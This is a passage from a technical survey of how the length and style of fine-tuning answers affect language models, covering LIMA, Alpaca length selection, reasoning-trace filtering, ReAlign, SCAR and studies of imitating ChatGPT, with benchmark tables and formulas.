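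Almost 80% of the refined version's gain came from the truthfulness test, where the score rose from 39.0 to 49.6. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, it rose only from 46.6 to 46.8, so the fine-tuning evidently left the model's knowledge almost unchanged. The unrefined long answers, which the judges preferred to LIMA's, were about two points behind LIMA here.

### Detail, difficulty or more to learn from

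Long answers might also be better training data because they contain more detail. Shen inspected 50 comparisons that the longest-answers model won against the full-Alpaca model. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well, GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, and a human check confirmed that the detail made it more helpful. GPT-4 chose a worse answer for its detail in only four. The sample is small and leaves out the comparisons that the longest-answers model lost, but it suggests that GPT-4 was often rewarding useful detail.

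Detailed answers can also include invented facts. When asked for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the model trained on all of Alpaca gave a plan that visited the same cities twice. The longest-answers model gave a much better plan with specific activities, but it also recommended a supposedly famous cheese that doesn't exist.

Another possibility is that long answers come from harder instructions. Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions with long Alpaca answers, so selecting for length brings in more essays and stories, which aren't necessarily harder than other tasks. Refinement also nearly doubled the win rate without changing the instructions, so their difficulty can't explain that gain. Isolating the effect of length would require short and long answers to the same instructions, with equally accurate content.

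Long answers also give the model more tokens to learn from. A thousand answers of 400 tokens provide 400,000 next-word predictions, while a thousand of 50 tokens provide 50,000. Zhao and colleagues observed that the training error fell more slowly on long answers, which they interpret as a sign that these are harder to memorize and teach more. They also trained Llama-2-7B on the shortest 1,000 answers and on a random 1,000, from three datasets:

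| Dataset | Longest against random: won | Lost | MT-Bench, shortest | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.1% | 9.9% | 1.78 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.7% | 31.2% | 2.34 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| OpenHermes | 84.3% | 5.3% | 1.46 | 4.06 | 4.18 |

On MT-Bench, most of the benefit comes from avoiding very short answers. Training on random answers instead of the shortest ones adds 1.7 to 2.6 points, while training on the longest answers instead of random ones adds at most 0.24. The second gain looks far larger in direct comparisons judged by PaLM-2.

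The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. The full Alpaca dataset contains the same long answers plus 51,000 others, and LIMA's answers are longer still, yet models trained on either usually did worse. A cleaner test would match the amount of training text. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that use tools, does this by comparing the set selected by length with a random set that has the same number of examples and trained tokens. The same control on Alpaca would show whether long answers improve the model more per token or just contain more tokens.

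### Selection from millions of examples

Later studies asked whether selection methods still work on the much larger datasets that developers use. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew training sets from OpenHermes, with over a million examples, and WildChat, from which they used more than 440,000 English conversations. None of the six established methods they tested was significantly better than random selection. They then grouped the examples into clusters of similar content and selected by length within each cluster. The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, math, coding, knowledge and instruction following:

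| Base model | Dataset | Five random sets | Selected by length | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

These tests don't depend on a judge's preferences, so the Llama result is good evidence that a model can learn something useful from long examples. With Qwen, selecting by length was no better than selecting at random. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long examples, but two models are too few to confirm that.

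Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, worked at a larger scale, selecting up to 2.5 million examples from 5.8 million, but didn't test length. Many methods again did worse than random selection. The best method picked examples similar to a few samples of the target task. The results also show that a chat benchmark can be misleading. A method called IFD, which favors examples whose answers are hard to predict from the instruction, scored 45.9 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, compared with 18.4 for random selection. But on SQuAD, where answers are short phrases from a passage, it scored 57.9, compared with 83.5 for random selection.

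### Long and short reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train smaller models on these traces. *Select2Reason* (2025) compared the longest, mid-length and shortest traces in a dataset, using 2%, 5% or 10% of the data. Here too, the longest examples gave the best results at every size.

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, used a gentler method. They kept a trace of *l* tokens with probability

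$$p = \left(\frac{l}{5000}\right)^{2.5}$$

A trace of 2,500 tokens has an 18% chance of being selected, and one of 5,000 tokens is always selected. A Llama model trained on 10,000 examples selected this way averaged 47.5 on four math and science benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for 10,000 random examples. Training on 500,000 random examples raised the average to 53.5, so the amount of data mattered much more than the length.

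Difficulty seems to explain part of the benefit. Selecting questions on which two models disagreed, a rough sign of difficulty, did about as well as selecting long traces. Selecting for a variety of reasoning strategies also beat random selection, even though the two sets had almost the same distribution of lengths. Li and colleagues conclude that length is hard to beat as a selection criterion but isn't the only cause of the benefit. Traces that another model rated as moderately verbose did better on average than the most verbose ones.

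Other researchers discard the longest traces. *SEER* (2025) first removes invalid outputs, then every trace longer than

$$\text{median}(l) + \text{median}\big(|l - \text{median}(l)|\big)$$

For traces of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 30,000 tokens, the cutoff is 5,000, so the filter removes only the 30,000-token trace. The filter is used because a few extremely long traces, often caused by loops or overthinking, can dominate what the model learns. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), training on only the important segments of long traces gave better accuracy and shorter outputs than training on complete traces.

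These findings are compatible. A long trace often means that the problem needed more work than other problems, but when one attempt at a problem is longer than the others, the model may have got stuck. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls, and that correct reasoning is shorter on average than incorrect reasoning.

### What very short answers do to an assistant

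If very short answers make poor training data for a base model, they might also damage a model that is already a good assistant. Shi, Kou and Zhou showed that this can happen in *InstructReplay* (November 2026). They taught new facts to three assistants with three to four billion parameters, using 9,600 questions with answers of about 30 tokens. Before this training, the assistants' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens.

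The models learned many of the facts, but their replies became curt across tasks. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the median reply shrank from 190 words to 20 and accuracy fell by 45 percentage points. When one prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote, the original model wrote 155 words. The fine-tuned model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which isn't in letter form and starts with a capital. Scores on MMLU, which Shi and colleagues measured from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points, so the models had kept most of their knowledge.

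Across 60 models fine-tuned with various methods, those whose replies shrank more also lost more accuracy on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Missing a required word count was only a small part of the problem, since the pass rate fell by 11 points on instructions about length but by at least 55 on those about format or specific content. Replies much longer than the original model's also failed more often, and those within 25% of its length failed least, so these results aren't evidence that longer is always better.

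The remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before the training starts. The new model then learns the facts while staying close to the original on these saved answers:

$$\min_\theta\; E\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + 0.25\, E\big[D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to give the answer *y* to a factual question *x*. The second penalizes differences from the original model $p_0$ at each point *h* in a saved answer. This cut the average drop in score on five general benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned about as many facts as before. Replies to IFEval prompts stayed at 85% of their original length.

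In a variant that trained directly on saved answers, Shi and colleagues replaced the model's own answers with the instruction dataset's answers to the same prompts. The average loss rose from 3.1 points to 7.5. The models' math solutions kept their original length, but math accuracy still fell by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the full method, so preserving length was not enough to preserve math ability. These results come from small models and short training runs, and larger assistants may lose less ability.

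## Rewriting training answers into a consistent form

Choosing training answers by length leaves their wording unchanged. Another approach is to write or rewrite the answers in one style. If fine-tuning mostly teaches a style, a model should learn it more easily from these answers than from answers in many styles.

### How LIMA's answers got one voice

For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of the 1,000 answers themselves and took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. They aimed for the uniform style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, they excluded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or mentioned other answers. In wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer".

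Many of the handwritten answers begin by acknowledging the question. For example, the reply to someone nervous about a first academic conference acknowledges that conferences can seem bewildering, then lists tips. Zhou and colleagues report that this consistent format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments, but they give no numbers. They suspect that the acknowledgment helps the model reason step by step. If so, the benefit could come from the acknowledgment rather than from consistency.

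Their published ablations don't settle this. They fine-tuned a 7B model on various sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the grade by about 0.5, while using up to 16 times as many filtered examples didn't raise it further. But the filters removed poorly rated answers as well as ones in the wrong style. The grading instructions also favored a particular style, because they reserved the top grade for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists.

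LIMA was unreliable when users specified the structure of an answer, so Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with such requirements, including a product page with three named parts. These were enough for the model to write a marketing plan under the requested headings, though its training data had no marketing plans. The only evidence for the improvement is a few sample outputs.

### ReAlign: a format for each task

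*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) automates the rewriting. Its method, ReAlign, keeps the instructions in an existing dataset and improves the answers in three steps:

1. **Classify the instruction.** A fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B model assigns it to one of 46 tasks, such as writing an email or solving a math puzzle. The model was right about 78% of the time on test questions.
2. **Find evidence.** For five tasks that depend on facts, including open questions and fact-checking, software runs a Google search and keeps the top five snippets.
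3. **Rewrite the answer.** GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrites it in a format that the researchers wrote by hand for that task.

If *q* is the instruction, *r* the old answer, *f* the format and *E* the evidence, the new answer is

$$\hat r = \text{LLM}(q, r, f, E)$$

The format for math puzzles has a short analysis, a list of steps, an explanation, and finally the result. The email format runs from the subject line to the signature. To design the formats, the researchers looked at formatting weaknesses in GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and at what users preferred.

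ReAlign leaves stories and poems unchanged, and it uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the format suits a request before rewriting the answer. If the new answer is less than half as long as the original, ReAlign treats the rewrite as failed and keeps the original. In three general datasets, it substantially changed only 16% to 30% of the answers, and the average length changed by at most about 10%.

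The gains on general questions were modest. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on each of the three datasets. ReAlign raised the AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-3.5, by 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points and changed MT-Bench scores by between −0.06 and +0.41.

Consistency probably doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers used rewritten answers for only 5% of Alpaca, they got about two-thirds of the improvement they got from the full method, which changed 30% of the answers. A dataset isn't uniform when only one answer in 20 has the new format. The model seems to have learned the better format from a small share of the data, much as LIMA learned new layouts from six examples.

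### Format or evidence?

The researchers also tested ReAlign without some of its parts, using LLaMA-2-13B and a dataset called Open-Platypus. The general score combines the chat benchmarks, and GPT-4 rated factuality from 1 to 10 on 100 questions with known answers:

| Training answers | General score | Knowledge tests | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.18 | 39.65 | 5.1 |
| ReAlign | 6.24 | 41.35 | 5.5 |
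| ReAlign without retrieved evidence | 6.18 | 40.6 | 5.3 |
| ReAlign with forced rewriting | 6.17 | 39.8 | 5.6 |

Without the evidence, factuality still rose by 0.2 points, half of the full gain. But the general score was the same as with the original answers, so there is no sign that the new format alone made the model a better assistant. All of these differences are small, and Open-Platypus was the dataset on which ReAlign helped least overall. Forcing every answer into a format slightly lowered the general score, perhaps because some formats conflicted with what the user had asked for.

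People and GPT-4 also compared the readability of the models' answers. Both favored ReAlign, but people judged more of the comparisons to be ties. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have paid too much attention to surface formatting.

### Why the math scores rose

ReAlign helped far more with math. The researchers rewrote all the answers in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without retrieving evidence. As a control, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo add detailed explanations without the ReAlign format. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved:

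| Training answers | Tokens per answer | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.8 | 61.3 |
| With explanations | 342 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.6 | 68.2 |

(The paper's main results give lower scores for Mistral, 57.6 before and 62.5 after.)

The explanations were slightly longer than the ReAlign answers but helped much less, and made Mistral worse. Extra length therefore can't explain ReAlign's gain. The format mattered less on harder competition problems, where LLaMA solved 6.1% with the original answers, 7.1% with ReAlign and 7.3% with explanations.

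Some of the improvement could come from the scoring, which took the last number in an answer as the result. ReAlign's format ends with the result, whereas a model that doesn't use this format might solve a problem, then mention another number and be marked wrong. This could matter most when the training and test problems differ. LLaMA solved 14.5% of the grade-school problems after training on the original answers to competition problems, and 25.2% after training on ReAlign's versions.

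Two variants of the format also beat the original answers. One separated the calculations from the text, and the other put special markers around equations. The researchers conclude that the formats people find most natural work best. Mistral's scores of 62.1% and 63.6% with the variants fit that conclusion, but LLaMA scored 57.0% with the markers, slightly more than with the standard format. These results support using a clear format more strongly than they support any particular one.

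### The same answers in different words

ReAlign may change the facts in an answer as well as its layout. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tried to hold the meaning constant. They distinguish two aspects of an answer's style:

- **Linguistic form** is how the answer presents its content, including its tone, sentence structure, linking words, punctuation and layout.
- **Instructional surprisal** is how unexpected the content is, given the instruction. Asked for a sorting algorithm, GPT-3.5-Turbo reliably suggests a standard one such as merge sort, while a person might suggest Stooge sort, a famously slow one.

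The usual definition of style would leave out the second, since choosing a different algorithm changes the substance of the answer. Li and colleagues estimate it from perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the *N* tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ of an answer *y* to an instruction *x*:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

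A dataset is consistent in surprisal if this number varies little from answer to answer.

They then compared three kinds of answers to the same instructions: answers written by people, the same answers reworded by a chat model without changing their meaning, and answers the chat model wrote from scratch. They dropped instructions where rewording had changed the perplexity too much, which left 407 from LIMA and 944 coding questions from Stack Exchange.

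Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the LIMA answers and measured its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on the coding answers and measured how often its programs worked on the first try. They also used GPT-4 to rate the correctness of the coding answers used for training.

| Training answers | Win rate, open questions (%) | Working programs (%) | Correctness of coding answers |
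|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.93 | 26.6 | 3.70 |
| Reworded by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.64 | 29.8 | 3.70 |
| From scratch, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.67 | 31.0 | 3.45 |
| Reworded by Llama-2-70B-chat | 3.96 | 29.8 | 3.54 |
| From scratch, Llama-2-70B-chat | 6.25 | 30.9 | 2.71 |
| Reworded by Llama-2-13B-chat | 3.77 | 26.6 | 2.68 |
| From scratch, Llama-2-13B-chat | 6.22 | 26.4 | 1.70 |

Rewording alone nearly doubled the win rate, although even the best model lost almost all its comparisons with GPT-4. Added lists can't be the reason, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewording reduced layout features, such as bullet points and headings, from 0.43 per sentence to 0.15. The judge was another Llama chat model, which may give higher scores to text that sounds like a chat model. That can't explain the coding gains, which depend on whether the programs work.

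The last row shows that a consistent style isn't always enough. Llama-2-13B-chat's coding answers were much more uniform in style than the human ones, but many were wrong, and the model trained on them did no better than one trained on human answers. On open-ended questions, training on the same chat model's answers worked very well, even though their quality was rated somewhat lower. Errors probably matter more in code, where one mistake can break a program. A judge may also miss errors in ordinary prose.

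The gain from rewording disappeared in a larger test. With all 10,000 coding questions, the models trained on human answers and on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewordings both succeeded on the first try 31.7% of the time. Training on answers written from scratch still helped, raising the success rate to 35.1%. With enough data, a model may be able to learn from answers with varied wording, in which case their content matters more.

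### Consistent or just familiar?

Even the smaller experiment doesn't prove that consistency caused the gains. On the LIMA instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewording made the answers only slightly more uniform in their variety of function words (the standard deviation fell from 20.5 to 18.4). It also made them easier to predict, lowering their average perplexity from 4.42 to 4.02. Answers written from scratch averaged 2.51. A base model might learn better from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers because their wording is already familiar.

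*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) tested familiarity more directly. The researchers had GPT-4 write several versions of the same answers, then sorted them into sets with lower and higher perplexity. A Mistral model trained on the more predictable versions of algebra answers solved 30% of the test problems, compared with 23% for the other set. Both sets came from the same model and had the same intended meaning, so this is good evidence that familiar wording helps. The difference was smaller on other tasks.

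Familiarity can also guide the choice of training data. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) puts one of the target model's own answers in the prompt as a style example, then measures how well the model predicts each candidate training answer. On grade-school math, this method picked the best kind of answer for Mistral-7B, while ordinary perplexity did not. Some researchers rewrite the data to fit the model. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) created training data by having Qwen3-30B rewrite Gemini's reasoning in Qwen's own style, with instructions to keep the logic and the final answer.

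### Ranking answers by style

Li and colleagues turned their findings into a selection method, also called SCAR. They trained a small network *R* to give the highest scores to answers from scratch, lower scores to reworded answers and the lowest to human ones. For each pair in which $y^a$ should rank above $y^b$, the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha - R(x, y^a) + R(x, y^b)\big)$$

Suppose the margin α is 1, the answer from scratch scores 2.0 and the human answer scores 1.5. The loss is then 0.5, and it reaches zero once the answer from scratch scores at least 1 higher than the human answer. Training skips pairs in which either answer falls below a minimum quality, so the network doesn't learn to give high scores to answers that are consistent but wrong. A second loss helps the network represent form and surprisal separately.

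The finished network scores every answer in a new dataset, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones. OLMo-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 3.86% after its developers fine-tuned it on 320,000 examples. The rate was 5.64% with 5,000 examples selected by SCAR and 4.08% with 2,500. The coding model StarCoder also did better with 2,500 selected examples than with the full 13,000. The full-data models were the developers' own releases, so their training settings may have differed too.

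*R* scores one answer at a time, but consistency is a property of a whole set. In effect, the network learns to recognize answers that resemble GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Choosing many such answers makes the set more uniform, but it also favors that model's other typical traits. When all the answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, SCAR was usually within 1 to 3 percentage points of other methods. Picking the longest answers matched SCAR on mixed synthetic data for open questions but did worse elsewhere.

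### A copied style can hide missing knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on a chat model's answers copies its abilities as well as its style. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

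The models had learned the style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, untuned LLaMA's answer also contained one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model with the most training data and 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

The content was often worse than it looked. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation was completely wrong. On the factual test Natural Questions, the scores were:

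| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training on more conversations didn't close the gap, but using a larger base model helped. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

The drop from 17 to 10 doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot facts, because a chatty answer can fail this test even if the fact is right. The similar factual questions had answers of only a few words, so training on them also taught the model the expected format. Shi and colleagues found a clear case in which the format of answers hid what assistants could do. On BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test, software couldn't extract an answer from 6% of responses before the assistants were trained on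 short factual answers, and from 45% afterward.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) also found, in *From Style to Facts*, that style is easier to teach than facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and another model matched 96.3% of the answers to the right tone. When they instead trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about recent events, it correctly answered only 11% of questions about them.

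The two sets of training data in this comparison differed in more than whether they taught style or facts. A tone takes an estimated five bits of information to specify, while the articles contained hundreds of facts. The tone data also had the same question-and-answer format as the test, but the articles didn't. In about 4,000 further experiments, question-and-answer data taught facts much better than articles did, and numbers were harder to teach than categories. Facts about the real world were not fundamentally harder to teach than facts about a persona's writing style. So fine-tuning can add knowledge, but making an answer sound more like an assistant's doesn't.

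Reasoning is harder to divide into style and substance. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that models could learn from long reasoning examples even when the examples reached wrong answers. The structure of the reasoning mattered much more than the content of individual steps. Unlike a friendly opener, checking and backtracking can help solve a problem. But *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that small models trained on larger models' reasoning often repeated themselves or kept reflecting without giving an answer.

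### Restyling a prompt and restyling training data

A thousand-token prompt like URIAL's has room for only a few styles, but a training set can hold examples of all 46 of ReAlign's formats. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to write emails and math solutions in different formats, while a prompted base model may use the same list format for both.

The difference is similar in conversation. Two-turn examples only partly fixed URIAL's weakness on follow-up questions. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46.

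Mistakes in training data are harder to undo than mistakes in a prompt, because a developer can delete a bad exemplar from a prompt but must retrain a fine-tuned model to remove what it learned from one. Adding facts to training answers is also riskier than adding them to a prompt. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a model on answers it doesn't have the knowledge to give may teach it to guess. ReAlign's use of search results could have this effect, although its factuality scores rose.

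None of these studies tested the same plain and restyled answers both in a prompt and as training data. Li and colleagues' three sets of answers would suit this test because they respond to the same instructions. Researchers could put a few answers from each set in a base model's prompt and check whether the reworded ones again beat the human ones. Three or so examples contain little inconsistency to remove, so a large gain would suggest that familiar wording matters more than consistency.
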